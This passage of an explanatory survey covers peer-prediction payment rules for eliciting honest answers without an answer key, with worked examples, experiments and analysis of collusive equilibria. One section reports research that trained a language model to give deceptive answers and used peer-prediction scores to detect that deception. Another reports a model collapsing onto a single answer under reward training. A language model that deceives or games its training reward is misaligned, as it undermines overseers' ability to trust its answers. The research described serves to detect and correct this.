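These payments depend on the assumption that a user who lies about the kettle will lie about the toaster in the same way. A dissatisfied kettle user who knows that the centre will pay for agreement on the kettle does better to lie, as under output agreement. A user who knows how the centre will use each answer can always say "satisfied" about the kettle and "dissatisfied" about the toaster, and earn 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 on average without trying either product.

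Faltings distinguishes between choosing a way of answering before and after seeing the signal. If users must treat all products alike and choose before trying any, honesty earns them 0.08 and always saying "satisfied" earns nothing. But after a bad experience with the kettle, a user is more likely to get a match by lying (0.60) than by telling the truth (0.40). Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, honesty is still the best choice after the bad experience if the others are honest. Faltings thinks it reasonable to assume a fixed way of answering when software reports sensor readings, but not when people write reviews.

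The centre can make such lies harder by hiding how it will use each answer and showing the questions to each respondent in a different random order. Shnayder and colleagues prove that respondents then gain nothing by varying their approach from question to question, as long as each answer depends only on the respondent's signal for that question. The questions also have to look alike in advance. Products on a review site may not meet this condition, because users may guess that a popular kettle has other reviewers and an obscure toaster does not. Questions about whether a restaurant is noisy and whether it serves wine don't meet it either, because people expect different answers to them.

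Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, found a simple fix that does not need the toaster. The centre pays a dollar if the user's answer about the kettle matches the peer's answer about the kettle, and deducts a dollar if it matches the peer's answer about the lamp, which the user has not tried.

| User's experience | Truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|
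| Satisfied | 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 |
| Dissatisfied | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 |

Honesty is now the best choice after either experience, and the average payment is still 0.08. A user has to answer only one question, although the peer has to answer two. Apart from a factor of two, the expected payments are the same as under the quadratic version of the Peer Truth Serum when its tally matches the prior, but here a single answer about the lamp replaces the tally.

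The user must not have tried the lamp, the product used for the deduction. Test takers avoid giving the same letter five times in a row, and graders compare one essay with the next, so an answer to one question can depend on signals about others. Suppose a user and a peer have both tried the kettle and the toaster, and the centre randomly chooses one for the payment and the other for the deduction. Under Correlated Agreement, a user who is delighted with the kettle and satisfied with the toaster expects to earn zero by answering honestly. By claiming to be disappointed with the toaster, the user expects to earn 0.11, because exaggerating the contrast makes it easier to tell the two products apart. If the deduction instead uses a product that the user has not tried, the user expects to gain 0.04 from an honest answer about the toaster and to lose 0.04 from the same lie.

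The repair makes honesty an equilibrium even against such strategies, but it doesn't guarantee that honesty pays the most if everybody uses them. Zhang and Schoenebeck designed a variant called matching agreement to provide that guarantee. It compares the user's answer with two of the peer's answers, and pays if the one about the same product is more likely than the other to be paired with the user's answer.

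### Multiplying two determinants

All these rules require the centre to know or estimate which answers tend to occur together. The centre could instead estimate the Shannon mutual information between two people's answers and pay that amount, but because the formula contains a logarithm, no fixed number of questions gives an estimate that is right on average for every population.

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, replaced mutual information with the determinant of the table of answer pairs. For two answers, this is the product of the two entries where the users agree minus the product of the two where they disagree. In the running example, it is

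0.68 × 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04.

The determinant is zero if the answers are unrelated. If a respondent alters their answers by any fixed rule, the determinant is multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. For example, if a user reports half of their bad experiences as good, the determinant halves to 0.02. If the peer does the same, it halves again, but the user would still do better by being honest. Honesty is therefore a best choice whatever the others do, as long as everyone treats all questions alike. Kong calls this property dominant truthfulness.

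The payment estimates the square of the determinant, so it is never negative on average. The centre divides the questions into two groups, counts the pairs of answers in each group, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. Squaring a single estimate would not work, because random errors would raise the average. Each group needs at least as many questions as there are possible answers, because each term of a determinant multiplies that many entries and each entry needs a different question. Two people must therefore answer at least four yes/no questions in common, or ten questions with five-star ratings.

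With only four questions, payments vary widely. In the example, honest users earn $0.0064 on average, but they receive nothing 98% of the time and otherwise gain or lose $1. If trying four products costs them the equivalent of $2.00, the centre must multiply the payments by more than 312. More questions make the payments steadier. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* points out that a respondent who always gives the same answer can avoid the risk of a negative score, while an honest respondent cannot. A user who dislikes risk may therefore prefer to give the same answer every time without trying the products.

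The determinant also can't distinguish honest answers from reversed ones. A user who always says the opposite of the truth changes the determinant's sign but not its square, and so earns as much as an honest user. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the same user would lose 0.08 on average.

The payments can rank people by accuracy without an answer key. Suppose students grade essays, and each student's accuracy is measured by the squared determinant of the joint probability matrix of their grades and the correct ones. The difference between two students' expected payments is then proportional to the difference in their accuracy. This result requires at least three informative graders whose errors are independent.

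*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) examines what happens when respondents consider all their questions together, as reviewers do when they avoid rejecting every paper in their batch. Honesty is still the best choice if everyone else treats each question separately, but it is no longer guaranteed to be the best choice if others also consider their questions together.

Kong (2026) proved in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that other formulas cannot avoid most of these difficulties. Kong considered rules that use a fixed number of questions and, for any population, pay nothing on average for unrelated answers and never reward a respondent for garbling their signals. If both people choose from the same number of answers, the expected payment under any such rule must contain the squared determinant as a factor. The rule therefore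 needs at least twice as many questions as there are possible answers to each. If one person gives a five-star rating and the other answers yes or no, the expected payment to the person giving stars must be zero.

The example with delighted users has three answers but only two levels of quality, so the determinant is zero and nobody expects to earn anything. Correlated Agreement pays 0.045 in the same case because the centre knows which answers tend to occur together.

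Faltings called the determinant mechanism "very promising" for settings where respondents can answer enough questions. But Faltings's 2023 list of successful trials includes none of the mechanisms described so far in this section, and many other proposals have no evidence from real respondents.

### Dividing by a square root

Another way to use many questions is to pay for exact matches, with higher payments for rare answers, as the Peer Truth Serum does. In *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2015) estimate the probability that two people who answer the same question both say x, and pay one divided by the square root of that probability for a match on x. In the running example, a match on "satisfied" pays 1/√0.68 = 1.21 and a match on "dissatisfied" pays 1/√0.08 = 3.54. A dissatisfied user expects 1.41 from telling the truth and 0.73 from lying, while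 a satisfied user expects 1.03 and 0.53.

This square-root agreement rule doesn't need the self-predicting condition. In the example with delighted users, a satisfied user expects 1.03 for answering truthfully and 0.88 for claiming to be delighted. A delighted user expects 1.41 for answering truthfully and 1.21 for claiming to be satisfied. Because the peer's answer and the user's are independent draws from the same frequencies, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that no false answer does better than the true one.

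Each person needs to answer only one question, but the centre needs many questions in total to estimate the probabilities. Honest users in the running example earn 1.11 on average, compared with 1 if everyone says "satisfied". Kamble and colleagues show that honesty approximately maximises payments, but only among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. Lehmann objects that answers that nearly match earn nothing, so two forecasters who say 8% and 9% are treated as if they disagreed completely.

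### Paying for whole datasets

Some respondents, such as a hospital with patient records or a shop with customer reviews, hold a dataset instead of a single signal. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, consider a buyer who wants data for machine learning and has no test data to check it. The buyer pays each provider according to the mutual information between the provider's dataset and everyone else's, which makes honest reporting an equilibrium.

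Suppose a shop has three reviews of the product in the running example, one satisfied and two dissatisfied. By Bayes' rule, the product is then good with probability 0.20, and another customer will be satisfied with probability 0.50. A second provider has one review. The centre can divide the probability of this review given the reviews the shop reports by its prior probability, and pay the shop the logarithm of the result. An honest shop receives ln(0.50 / 0.80) = −0.47 if the second provider's review is positive and ln(0.50 / 0.20) = 0.92 if it is negative, so it expects 0.22. If it reports all three of its reviews as satisfied, it expects −0.24.

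This is the peer-prediction method with the logarithmic rule, except that the signal is a dataset. The centre again has to know the prior and the satisfaction rates of good and bad products. For real datasets, it needs a statistical model that shows what one provider's data imply about another's. If that model is wrong, the incentives may be wrong too. The payments also depend only on what the data imply, so changes to the data that don't affect those implications don't reduce the provider's payment.

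Chen, Shen and Zheng also treat the case where providers deliver new data every day, drawn independently from the same distribution, so the days resemble many similar questions. Their mechanism can then keep within a budget and ensure that honest providers do not expect to lose money, whatever the distribution. When the centre collects data only once, they can guarantee this only for some distributions. Kong's 2026 paper mentions newer work that uses determinants to score the reliability of datasets and ranks the datasets correctly under several definitions of reliability.

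Faltings describes another approach, in which the centre pays providers according to how much their data reduce a model's errors on test data. This approach needs fewer assumptions about how the providers' data are related, but the centre must have test data it trusts. It also does not always reward honesty, because a false report sometimes improves the model faster than a true one.

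## Can predictions be collected more cheaply?

A centre with no similar questions to draw on still needs to know how its respondents expect each other to answer, but it doesn't need a full prediction from everyone. It can ask a few people for predictions and use these to calculate everyone's payment. It can also offer respondents a bet, which shows whether their expectation is above or below a price without asking them for a number, or have a language model make the predictions.

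### Predictions from a few respondents

Blake Riley proposed truth serums with optional predictions in 2014. That work became part of choice-matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues present in *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (2019). Part of each respondent's payment is the average prediction score of others who gave the same answer, so the survey organiser can pay people who make no prediction based on that part alone.

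Suppose 1,000 people use the product from the running example, and the centre asks only 50 of them for predictions. A dissatisfied user who isn't asked for a prediction still expects to earn more by being grouped with the dissatisfied predictors than with the satisfied ones. The centre therefore collects 950 fewer predictions without weakening this user's incentive to answer truthfully. However, if the product is good, only about five of the 50 predictors will be dissatisfied, and every dissatisfied user's payment will depend on how carefully those five predict.

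Respondents receive nothing unless each answer is given by at least one predictor other than themselves. If the product is good, the chance that no predictor is dissatisfied is 0.5% with 50 predictors and 12% with 20.

The smallest possible group has two more members than there are possible answers, so the product needs at least four users. With only four, the incentive to be honest is very weak. A user is paid only if the other three disagree with one another, so the user does best to predict as though they will. The best prediction is then 0.60 after a good experience and 0.50 after a bad one, instead of 0.85 and 0.60. Under the quadratic rule, a satisfied user therefore gains at most 0.006 from honesty, compared with up to 0.125 in a large group.

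Choice-matching also works only if people who give the same answer make similar predictions and people who give different answers make different ones. This condition fails if everyone already knows how common each answer is, as with gender. Cvitanić and colleagues suggest combining such a question with a less predictable one, such as which drink people prefer, and asking respondents to predict how common each combination of answers is. Some respondents may also lie to join a group that predicts well. In a survey about occupations, someone might claim to be a labour economist because labour economists know how common each occupation is.

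The second task can be a choice instead of a prediction. A company testing a new product could ask people to rate it and to choose an existing product from a list, then give each person either their own choice or the choice of someone who gave the new product the same rating. People who lied about their rating would risk receiving something chosen by people with different tastes. An experimenter could also ask people which insurance they have bought, and sometimes pay them according to gambles chosen by others with the same insurance.

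These tasks require no probabilities, but the centre has to find one in which two people make the same choice exactly when they give the same answer. A task can fail this condition if, for example, two users who are dissatisfied with a kettle want different things instead. Cvitanić and colleagues think choice-matching may be easier to explain than the alternatives. Zawojska and Krawczyk's Warsaw survey doesn't settle this, because it compared choice-matching only with no incentive.

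### Buying and selling at a random price

*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the prediction with a decision to trade. Respondents trade an asset whose value is the share of people who say "satisfied". If a very large group answers honestly, a satisfied user expects this value to be 0.85, and a dissatisfied user expects 0.60.

After everyone has answered, the centre draws a price at random between 0 and 1. Users who said "satisfied" can buy the asset at this price, and those who said "dissatisfied" can sell it. The centre takes the other side of each trade, but it buys from the sellers only if most potential buyers want to buy, and sells to the buyers only if most potential sellers want to sell. When the other users are honest, trades therefore happen only at prices between 0.60 and 0.85.

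At a price of 0.70, a satisfied user buys and expects to gain 0.15, while a dissatisfied user sells and expects to gain 0.10. A dissatisfied user who had claimed to be satisfied could only buy, and would earn nothing, because they would want to buy only at prices below 0.60, where the centre refuses to trade. Across all possible prices, an honest user of either kind expects to gain an average of (0.85 − 0.60)² / 2 = 0.031.

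Users could not simply trade with each other. If a satisfied buyer and a dissatisfied seller knew each other's opinions, both would expect the asset to be worth 0.70, and no price would offer both a profit. Because both sides expect to profit from the centre, the centre has to subsidise the market. In the example, the subsidy averages 0.031 per user, although three quarters of the time the price falls outside the range and nobody trades.

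In a Bayesian market, respondents make a yes-or-no decision instead of reporting a probability, and the centre doesn't need to know the prior. But the market works only for questions with two answers. For a five-star rating, Baillon suggests dividing respondents into four groups and asking each group about a different rating, such as "Is your answer three stars?" The centre can then estimate how common each rating is, but it doesn't learn each person's rating.

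### Betting against a known expectation

If the centre knows the share of satisfied users that people expected before trying the product, it can skip the trading decision. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) treats the answer as a bet. In the example, where the expected share is 0.80, a user who says "satisfied" receives the actual share of satisfied users minus 0.80, and a user who says "dissatisfied" receives 0.80 minus the actual share. If the others are honest, a satisfied user expects to gain 0.05 from telling the truth and a dissatisfied user expects to gain 0.20. Lying turns these gains into losses of the same size.

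Respondents give only an answer, and the centre supplies the information about beliefs as a single number, which must be between 0.60 and 0.85 in this case. Respondents may disagree about how likely the product is to be good or bad, as long as they have the same average expectation.

Baillon and colleagues tested whether peer betting encourages effort. They recruited 210 students, all US citizens, to play ten rounds of an online game. In each round, participants saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls and guessed which one a virtual coin toss had selected. They could see a ball from the selected box if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. One group received a flat fee, another gained 20 pence for each right guess and lost 20 pence for each wrong one, and a third earned money through peer betting.

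The peer-betting group did the counting 14 to 16 percentage points more often than the flat-fee group, and the group paid for accuracy did it 23 points more often. Peer betting therefore produced about two thirds of the increase that paying for accuracy did, although its payments didn't depend on which box was correct. Participants who saw a ball usually chose the box it pointed to, whatever the payment rule. They had no reason to lie, so this experiment does not test honesty. Only four of the 210 participants failed a closing quiz about the payments, which suggests that people can follow the peer-betting rule even if they find it less clear than a flat fee.

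In a second experiment, people had a mild reason to lie. About 640 UK students responded to eight statements about situations that broke Covid-19 guidance in autumn 2020, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. The peer-betting group bet on whether more or fewer people would admit to each situation than in the previous week.

When the statements were about whether something had happened "at least once", the peer-betting group admitted to it 8 to 11 percentage points more often than the flat-fee group. There was no clear difference for "at least twice". Another group saw the previous week's figures but received a flat fee, and its answers did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary flat-fee group.

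The extra admissions may reflect honesty, but people who thought the previous week's figure was too low would also have bet on "true", whatever they had done. This is a particular concern for the first week, when the figures came from only 50 people who had answered differently worded questions without incentives. In the second week, the figures came from the first week's peer-betting group, and admissions still rose by 8 or 9 points.

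### Betting on one product against another

Baillon and Xu (2021), in *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, propose bets that need no price. Users bet on whether their product will have a higher or lower satisfaction rate than a similar product chosen at random. They win a fixed prize if they are right and nothing if the rates are equal.

| User's experience | Chance of winning by betting "higher" | Chance of winning by betting "lower" |
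|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% |
| Satisfied | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% |
| Dissatisfied | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% |

The user's choice of bet reveals their experience, and trying the product before betting raises the average chance of winning from 16% to 24%. Since both bets offer the same prize, users only have to prefer a better chance of winning it. The incentive therefore works for people who dislike risk, unlike most of the payment rules described so far. Users can also have different priors, as long as each user has the same expectations of both products beforehand.

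The centre again needs similar products, but each user has to try only one, and four people are enough. The ratings can also come from elsewhere. For example, a studio could ask people at a film preview to bet on whether the film will earn more than another of the same type.

### One forecast from each person

A centre can also collect predictions without asking for answers. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), people take turns forecasting a fact that nobody will check, such as whether the product in the example is good. A satisfied user who goes first would say 90%. A dissatisfied user who sees this forecast would lower it to 60%.

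After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The centre then pays people for how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast in place of the truth. The final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and so usually knows more than anyone before. The last few people receive a flat fee, because too few others followed them for the final forecast to be a good test of theirs.

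Each person gives only one number, and the centre gets a forecast that combines everyone's information. The method requires people to answer one after another, share a common prior and have signals that are independent given the truth. The question must also have a true answer, even if nobody can find it out, so the method doesn't suit questions about taste.

Lehmann describes encouraging evidence for a related method. In a trial by Karger and colleagues, 1,284 people made ten forecasts. Some learned that they would earn the most by matching the predictions of people with a record of accurate forecasting, and they forecast more accurately than people without incentives. But they may have seen those experts as a near-perfect guide to the truth, and ordinary respondents would not be such a guide.

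### Separating answers from predictions

In a mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu, which *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* adapts, most people only answer and somebody else predicts. Each round has a source, a target and an expert. The expert predicts the target's answer twice, once before and once after seeing the source's answer. The source receives

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

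where both probabilities come from the expert. The payment is positive if the source's answer helped the expert predict the target's.

Suppose the expert has not tried the product but has the same prior as the users. The expert first predicts a 0.80 probability that the target will be satisfied, then changes it to 0.85 or 0.60.

| Source's answer | Expert's new prediction for "satisfied" | Payment if the target answers "satisfied" | Payment if the target answers "dissatisfied" |
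|---|---|---|---|
| "satisfied" | 0.85 | +0.061 | −0.288 |
| "dissatisfied" | 0.60 | −0.288 | +0.693 |

If the target is honest, a dissatisfied source expects 0.105 from telling the truth and −0.079 from lying. A satisfied source expects 0.008 from telling the truth and −0.141 from lying. These are the payments of the peer-prediction method with the logarithmic rule, apart from an amount the source can't influence. The expert supplies the probabilities that the centre would otherwise have to know.

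The logarithmic rule also sets the expert's payment for both predictions, so the expert has a reason to make them carefully. The target earns nothing, but when people answer, they don't know whether they will be the source or the target.

One expert can serve many respondents, but the expert's beliefs have to be close to theirs. An expert who starts 99% sure the product is good predicts 0.898 after hearing "satisfied" and 0.871 after hearing "dissatisfied". A satisfied source, who believes the true probability is 0.85, then does better by claiming to be dissatisfied.

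### Language models as experts

A language model can calculate the probability of any given text, while no human expert could state the probability of every possible hotel review. Comparing the probability of one review with and without another person's review as input shows how much the second review helps to predict the first. Lu and colleagues used language models for peer prediction in academic peer review in 2024.

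In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen use language models as respondents too. Each respondent s receives the total

Σ [ ln Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln Pⱼ(Aₜ) ],

where Aₛ is its own answer, Aₜ is the answer of a target t, and Pⱼ is the probability given by an expert j. The sum covers all targets and experts. This is the source's payment from the previous example, applied to whole explanations that are often several hundred words long.

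The researchers first trained a model with eight billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers that scored well under this formula. This second round of training used no correct answers, and the expert was a model about one sixtieth the size. The larger model regained most of its lost accuracy. Asking a judge model to rate each answer directly worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

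The scores could also distinguish honest models from deceptive ones, and did so better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu, Carroll and Allen argue that a strong expert can work out much of the target's answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference, while a weak expert depends on the source, so a misleading answer lowers the score more.

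Choosing the wrong expert can produce scores that favour incorrect answers. In one comparison, an expert with seven billion parameters tended to give correct answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.16), while a judge of the same size tended to rate them higher (0.24). The researchers recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers, but a centre that asks only about opinions has no such questions.

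The method's results also varied by subject and were best in mathematics, where questions usually have an answer key. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

The basic theorem assumes that all respondents and experts share a common prior. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more on average. A second theorem allows priors to differ if respondents and experts come from the same population and there are enough of both. The number that guarantees approximate honesty is

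16 × (I + L)/ε × ln( (I + L)/ε + |A|/δ ).

Here I is the limit on how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another, L is the limit on how much people's priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by lying.

With I + L set to 1, ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, the theorem gives 626 respondents and 626 experts for a question with two answers, and nearly 800,000 of each for free text of up to about a thousand characters. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the main training experiment used only four respondents and one expert, but the theorem does not explain why that worked.

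Machine predictions save respondents work but require computing time. Scoring two models with eight billion parameters each on 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, while having a judge rate one such model took 10 to 30 hours. The experiments had no human respondents, so they do not show whether people would trust a payment that depends on a language model's probabilities.

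## Can respondents profit by agreeing on something other than the truth?

Most of the guarantees described so far apply to a single respondent whose peers answer honestly, but a group may settle on another way of answering. Suppose all users say "satisfied" whatever their experience. The centre learns nothing, but under output agreement no user gains by answering differently, because a lone "dissatisfied" would match no one else's answer. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium.

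Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why equilibria with uninformative answers are unavoidable when the centre only compares reports with one another. If nobody else's report depends on their experience of a product, a user's own experience doesn't help to match or predict those reports. Uninformative answers also save the effort of trying the product.

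All users could also report the opposite of their experience. These answers contain as much information as honest ones, but a centre that takes them at face value will think a good product is bad. Kong and Schoenebeck show that no truthful, detail-free mechanism can always pay strictly more for honest answers than for answers relabelled in this way. Users who reverse their answers send the same reports as honest users of a mirror-image product, one that disappoints people as reliably as the original pleases them. A centre that doesn't know the prior must pay both groups the same. If it paid more for honesty than for reversal with the original product, it would therefore do the opposite with the mirror-image product.

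The table shows average payments in the running example when everyone answers the same way and predicts accordingly. The public tally starts at the prior, and its payments include the extra one added earlier.

| Payment rule | Honest | All "satisfied" | All "dissatisfied" | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-prediction table (quadratic) | 0.70 | 0.955 | 0.28 | not stable |
| Public tally | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5.00 | not stable |
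| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 1.68 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Original serum, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original serum, information score doubled | 0.078 | 0 | 0 | 0.078 |

Under the public tally, users profit most by all claiming to be dissatisfied. The profit shrinks as the false answers enter the tally, but the group can then switch to "satisfied". If users always chose the rarer answer, they would keep the tally near 50% and earn about 2 each. Faltings and colleagues find an equilibrium of this kind for each answer that the tally under-represents. They count it as helpful reporting, because it moves the tally towards what respondents believe, and they expect respondents to avoid over-represented answers. But the payments don't enforce this, because a user who stops saying "dissatisfied" while everyone else continues will match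 nobody.

A centre that knows the prior can make honesty the most profitable equilibrium for two-answer questions if there are enough respondents. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) does this by adjusting the peer-prediction method to penalise uninformative equilibria. This is impossible with two respondents, but 30 are enough for one prior the paper examines. Larger groups help because honest people are less likely to all agree by chance. In the running example, two honest users of the same product give the same answer 76% of the time, but 29 do so only 4% of the time, so a penalty for unanimity would rarely affect a large honest group.

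### What the predictions prevent

The original Bayesian Truth Serum doesn't need the prior to make unanimity unprofitable. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, that answer's information score is zero. If everyone makes the best possible prediction, no shared way of answering has a higher average information score than honesty.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* shows that, in very large groups, respondents who agree to answer dishonestly get the same average information score as honest respondents if their answers still reveal their signals, as when everyone reverses their answer. Their average score is strictly lower if two different signals can lead to the same answer.

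This protection applies to the information score, not to the group's total payment, which is zero under equal weights whether or not people are honest. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Riley's serum with optional predictions is also zero-sum, so respondents' total payment is the same in every equilibrium.

Giving the information score more weight makes honesty pay more than unanimity, but it also lets groups that can enforce an agreement exploit the scoring. Suppose all users say "satisfied" but predict that only 1% will. Each has an information score of ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 and a prediction score of −4.6. If the information score counts double, each user earns 4.6, compared with 0.078 for honesty. The agreement isn't an equilibrium, because any user could gain by secretly making an accurate prediction. The prediction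 score therefore protects the centre only if each respondent tries to maximise their own payment.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* reports a related failure from training a language model on these scores, using 64 of its responses to each question as the respondents. With the information score as the only reward, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model ended up giving the same answer whether or not the user had expressed an opinion. Weighting both scores equally worked well for that model, but another model still collapsed onto one answer. Unanimous responses receive a full score of zero, but because they all receive the same score, training does not push the model toward a different answer.

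### The robust version

Sources seem to disagree about whether the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, designed for small groups, avoids bad equilibria. Kong and Schoenebeck listed it among the mechanisms whose equilibria other than truth-telling nobody had analysed. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown later proved that it has uninformative equilibria with the highest possible payment. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, also found such equilibria but showed that they are unstable in a model with normally distributed signals.

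These results are compatible. If everyone says "satisfied" and predicts it with certainty, the centre doesn't shift the predictions, so a user's own answer doesn't affect their payment. Everyone receives the maximum of 2, compared with an average of 1.68 for honesty, and nobody can gain by deviating.

Nobody would lose by giving a different answer either, which makes the agreement fragile. Suppose one in ten dissatisfied users starts telling the truth and everyone adjusts their predictions. "Dissatisfied" is now slightly more common than a dissatisfied user expects others to predict, so this user also gains by telling the truth. But the gain is only 0.0015, and the group's total payment falls as more users tell the truth. Under the robust version, individuals therefore have only a weak reason to leave an agreement that the group has a strong reason to keep.

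A randomized variant fixes the total payment, so the group earns the same in every equilibrium, honest or not. The final mechanism in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* also uses predictions, but with at least seven respondents, its honest equilibrium pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except relabellings of the honest one.

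### Players who learned to coordinate

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser expected people to choose the honest equilibrium, because respondents often can't communicate and many prefer to be honest. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers. In their game, children visit one of two equally likely houses on Halloween. Each child secretly receives either M&M's or gummy bears, and a clown pays them for saying which. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other. The payment rule came from Jurca and Faltings's generalisation of the peer-prediction method and didn't require workers to make predictions.

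Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk to each other, but each saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. The researchers ran about 100 games with each of four payment tables, and 411 people played alone for a flat fee.

| Payments | Players | Average if all honest | Games ending in coordinated answers | Players honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for agreeing on M&M's | 3 | $0.91 | 46% (all "M&M's") | about 15% |
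| Equal for agreeing on either sweet | 3 | $0.98 | 36% (all "gummy bears") | at most 32% |
| No unanimous equilibrium | 4 | $0.90 | under 5% | 20% |
| Unanimity pays only $0.15 | 4 | $0.50 | under 2% | 16% |
| Flat fee of $0.90 | 1 | – | – | about 67% |

With the first table, players who agreed on M&M's received the maximum of $1.50 per round. The second table gave players no reason to prefer either sweet, but many groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. In the exit survey, players explained that they had done this deliberately. The other two tables discouraged unanimity, but none of these games ended with everyone honest, and with the third table more than half of the players answered almost at random.

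Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that such payments may do harm when honesty is no harder than strategic behaviour. The experiment shows clearly that people can learn to coordinate without talking. The comparison with the flat fee is weaker, because players paid that fee were alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the presence of other players may have changed behaviour as well as the payments. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable. Twenty rounds with the same partners gave players a good chance to learn to coordinate, which someone answering a single survey doesn't have. Because no group made predictions, the experiment can't show whether the Bayesian Truth Serum would have done better.

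### Shared cues and spot checks

Rules that use many questions pay nothing if everyone gives the same answer to every question, but respondents can still coordinate on something that varies between questions. Graders, for example, could base their grades on an essay's length, which they can see at a glance. In the running example, suppose half of the products come in red boxes and half in blue ones, regardless of quality. Users could say "satisfied" for every red box and "dissatisfied" for every blue one without trying any of the products.

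| Payment rule | Honest reports of experience | Reports of box colour |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Square-root agreement | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| Determinant rule, four products | 0.0064 | 0.25 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| Original serum, information score doubled | 0.078 | 0 |

Reporting colour pays better under the first four rules because users never disagree about it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that any detail-free mechanism for three or more respondents has this problem in some situations, because it has no way to identify which signal it is collecting. If people's impressions of the packaging were distributed exactly like their experiences of the product, the centre would have to pay the same for both, even though the impressions take no effort.

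They leave out the original serum because its guarantee needs an infinite group. The serum doesn't reward reporting box colour, or any other cue that everyone sees the same way, because everyone predicts the resulting answers correctly. But it can still reward low-effort cues that people perceive differently. Suppose half of all products look well made to 90% of users and the other half to only 10%. Reporting this impression has an average information score of 0.146, almost twice the score for reporting real experiences.

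Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose checking some answers against a trusted report, such as a teaching assistant's grade, and paying a flat fee for the rest. If the checks reward genuine evaluation enough to cover the effort, honesty is each respondent's best choice whatever the others do. For every detail-free mechanism the researchers examined, replacing the flat fee with a peer-prediction payment never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the equilibrium that pays respondents most.

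Suppose trying a product costs a user 0.50, and a trusted tester's experience is as variable as a user's. The centre scores checked answers by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, using the tester as the peer and multiplying the payments by 25. An honest user then expects 2.00 from a check, and someone who reports the box colour expects nothing. If unchecked answers earn a flat fee, the centre needs to check only a quarter of answers. If they earn peer payments on the same scale, reporting the colour pays 12.50 without a check, and the centre has to check at least 88% of answers.

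The theorem matters most if respondents would find the best-paid equilibrium. A centre that trusts strangers not to coordinate might accept honesty as one equilibrium among several, which requires no checks. The comparison also ignores the total paid to respondents, which is reasonable for grades or points but less so for money.

Others have tried to cover more people with a few checks. In a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe, trusted graders check only the top layer of students, and each layer is then used to check the one below. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the incentives at the top are strong enough, but students have to know which layer they are in. Frongillo and colleagues accept that it seems impossible to rule out shared cues entirely. Spot checks work for essays and perhaps for hotels, but a pollster has no trusted report of someone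 else's opinion to check answers against.

### Experiences that don't fit the answers

Even without an agreement, answers can lose their intended meaning. Most people's satisfaction is a matter of degree, though the running example treats users as either satisfied or dissatisfied. Frongillo and colleagues study respondents who observe a number and choose between two answers. Suppose each user's satisfaction is the sum of the product's quality and personal luck, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The centre asks users to say "satisfied" if their satisfaction is above an announced cut-off.

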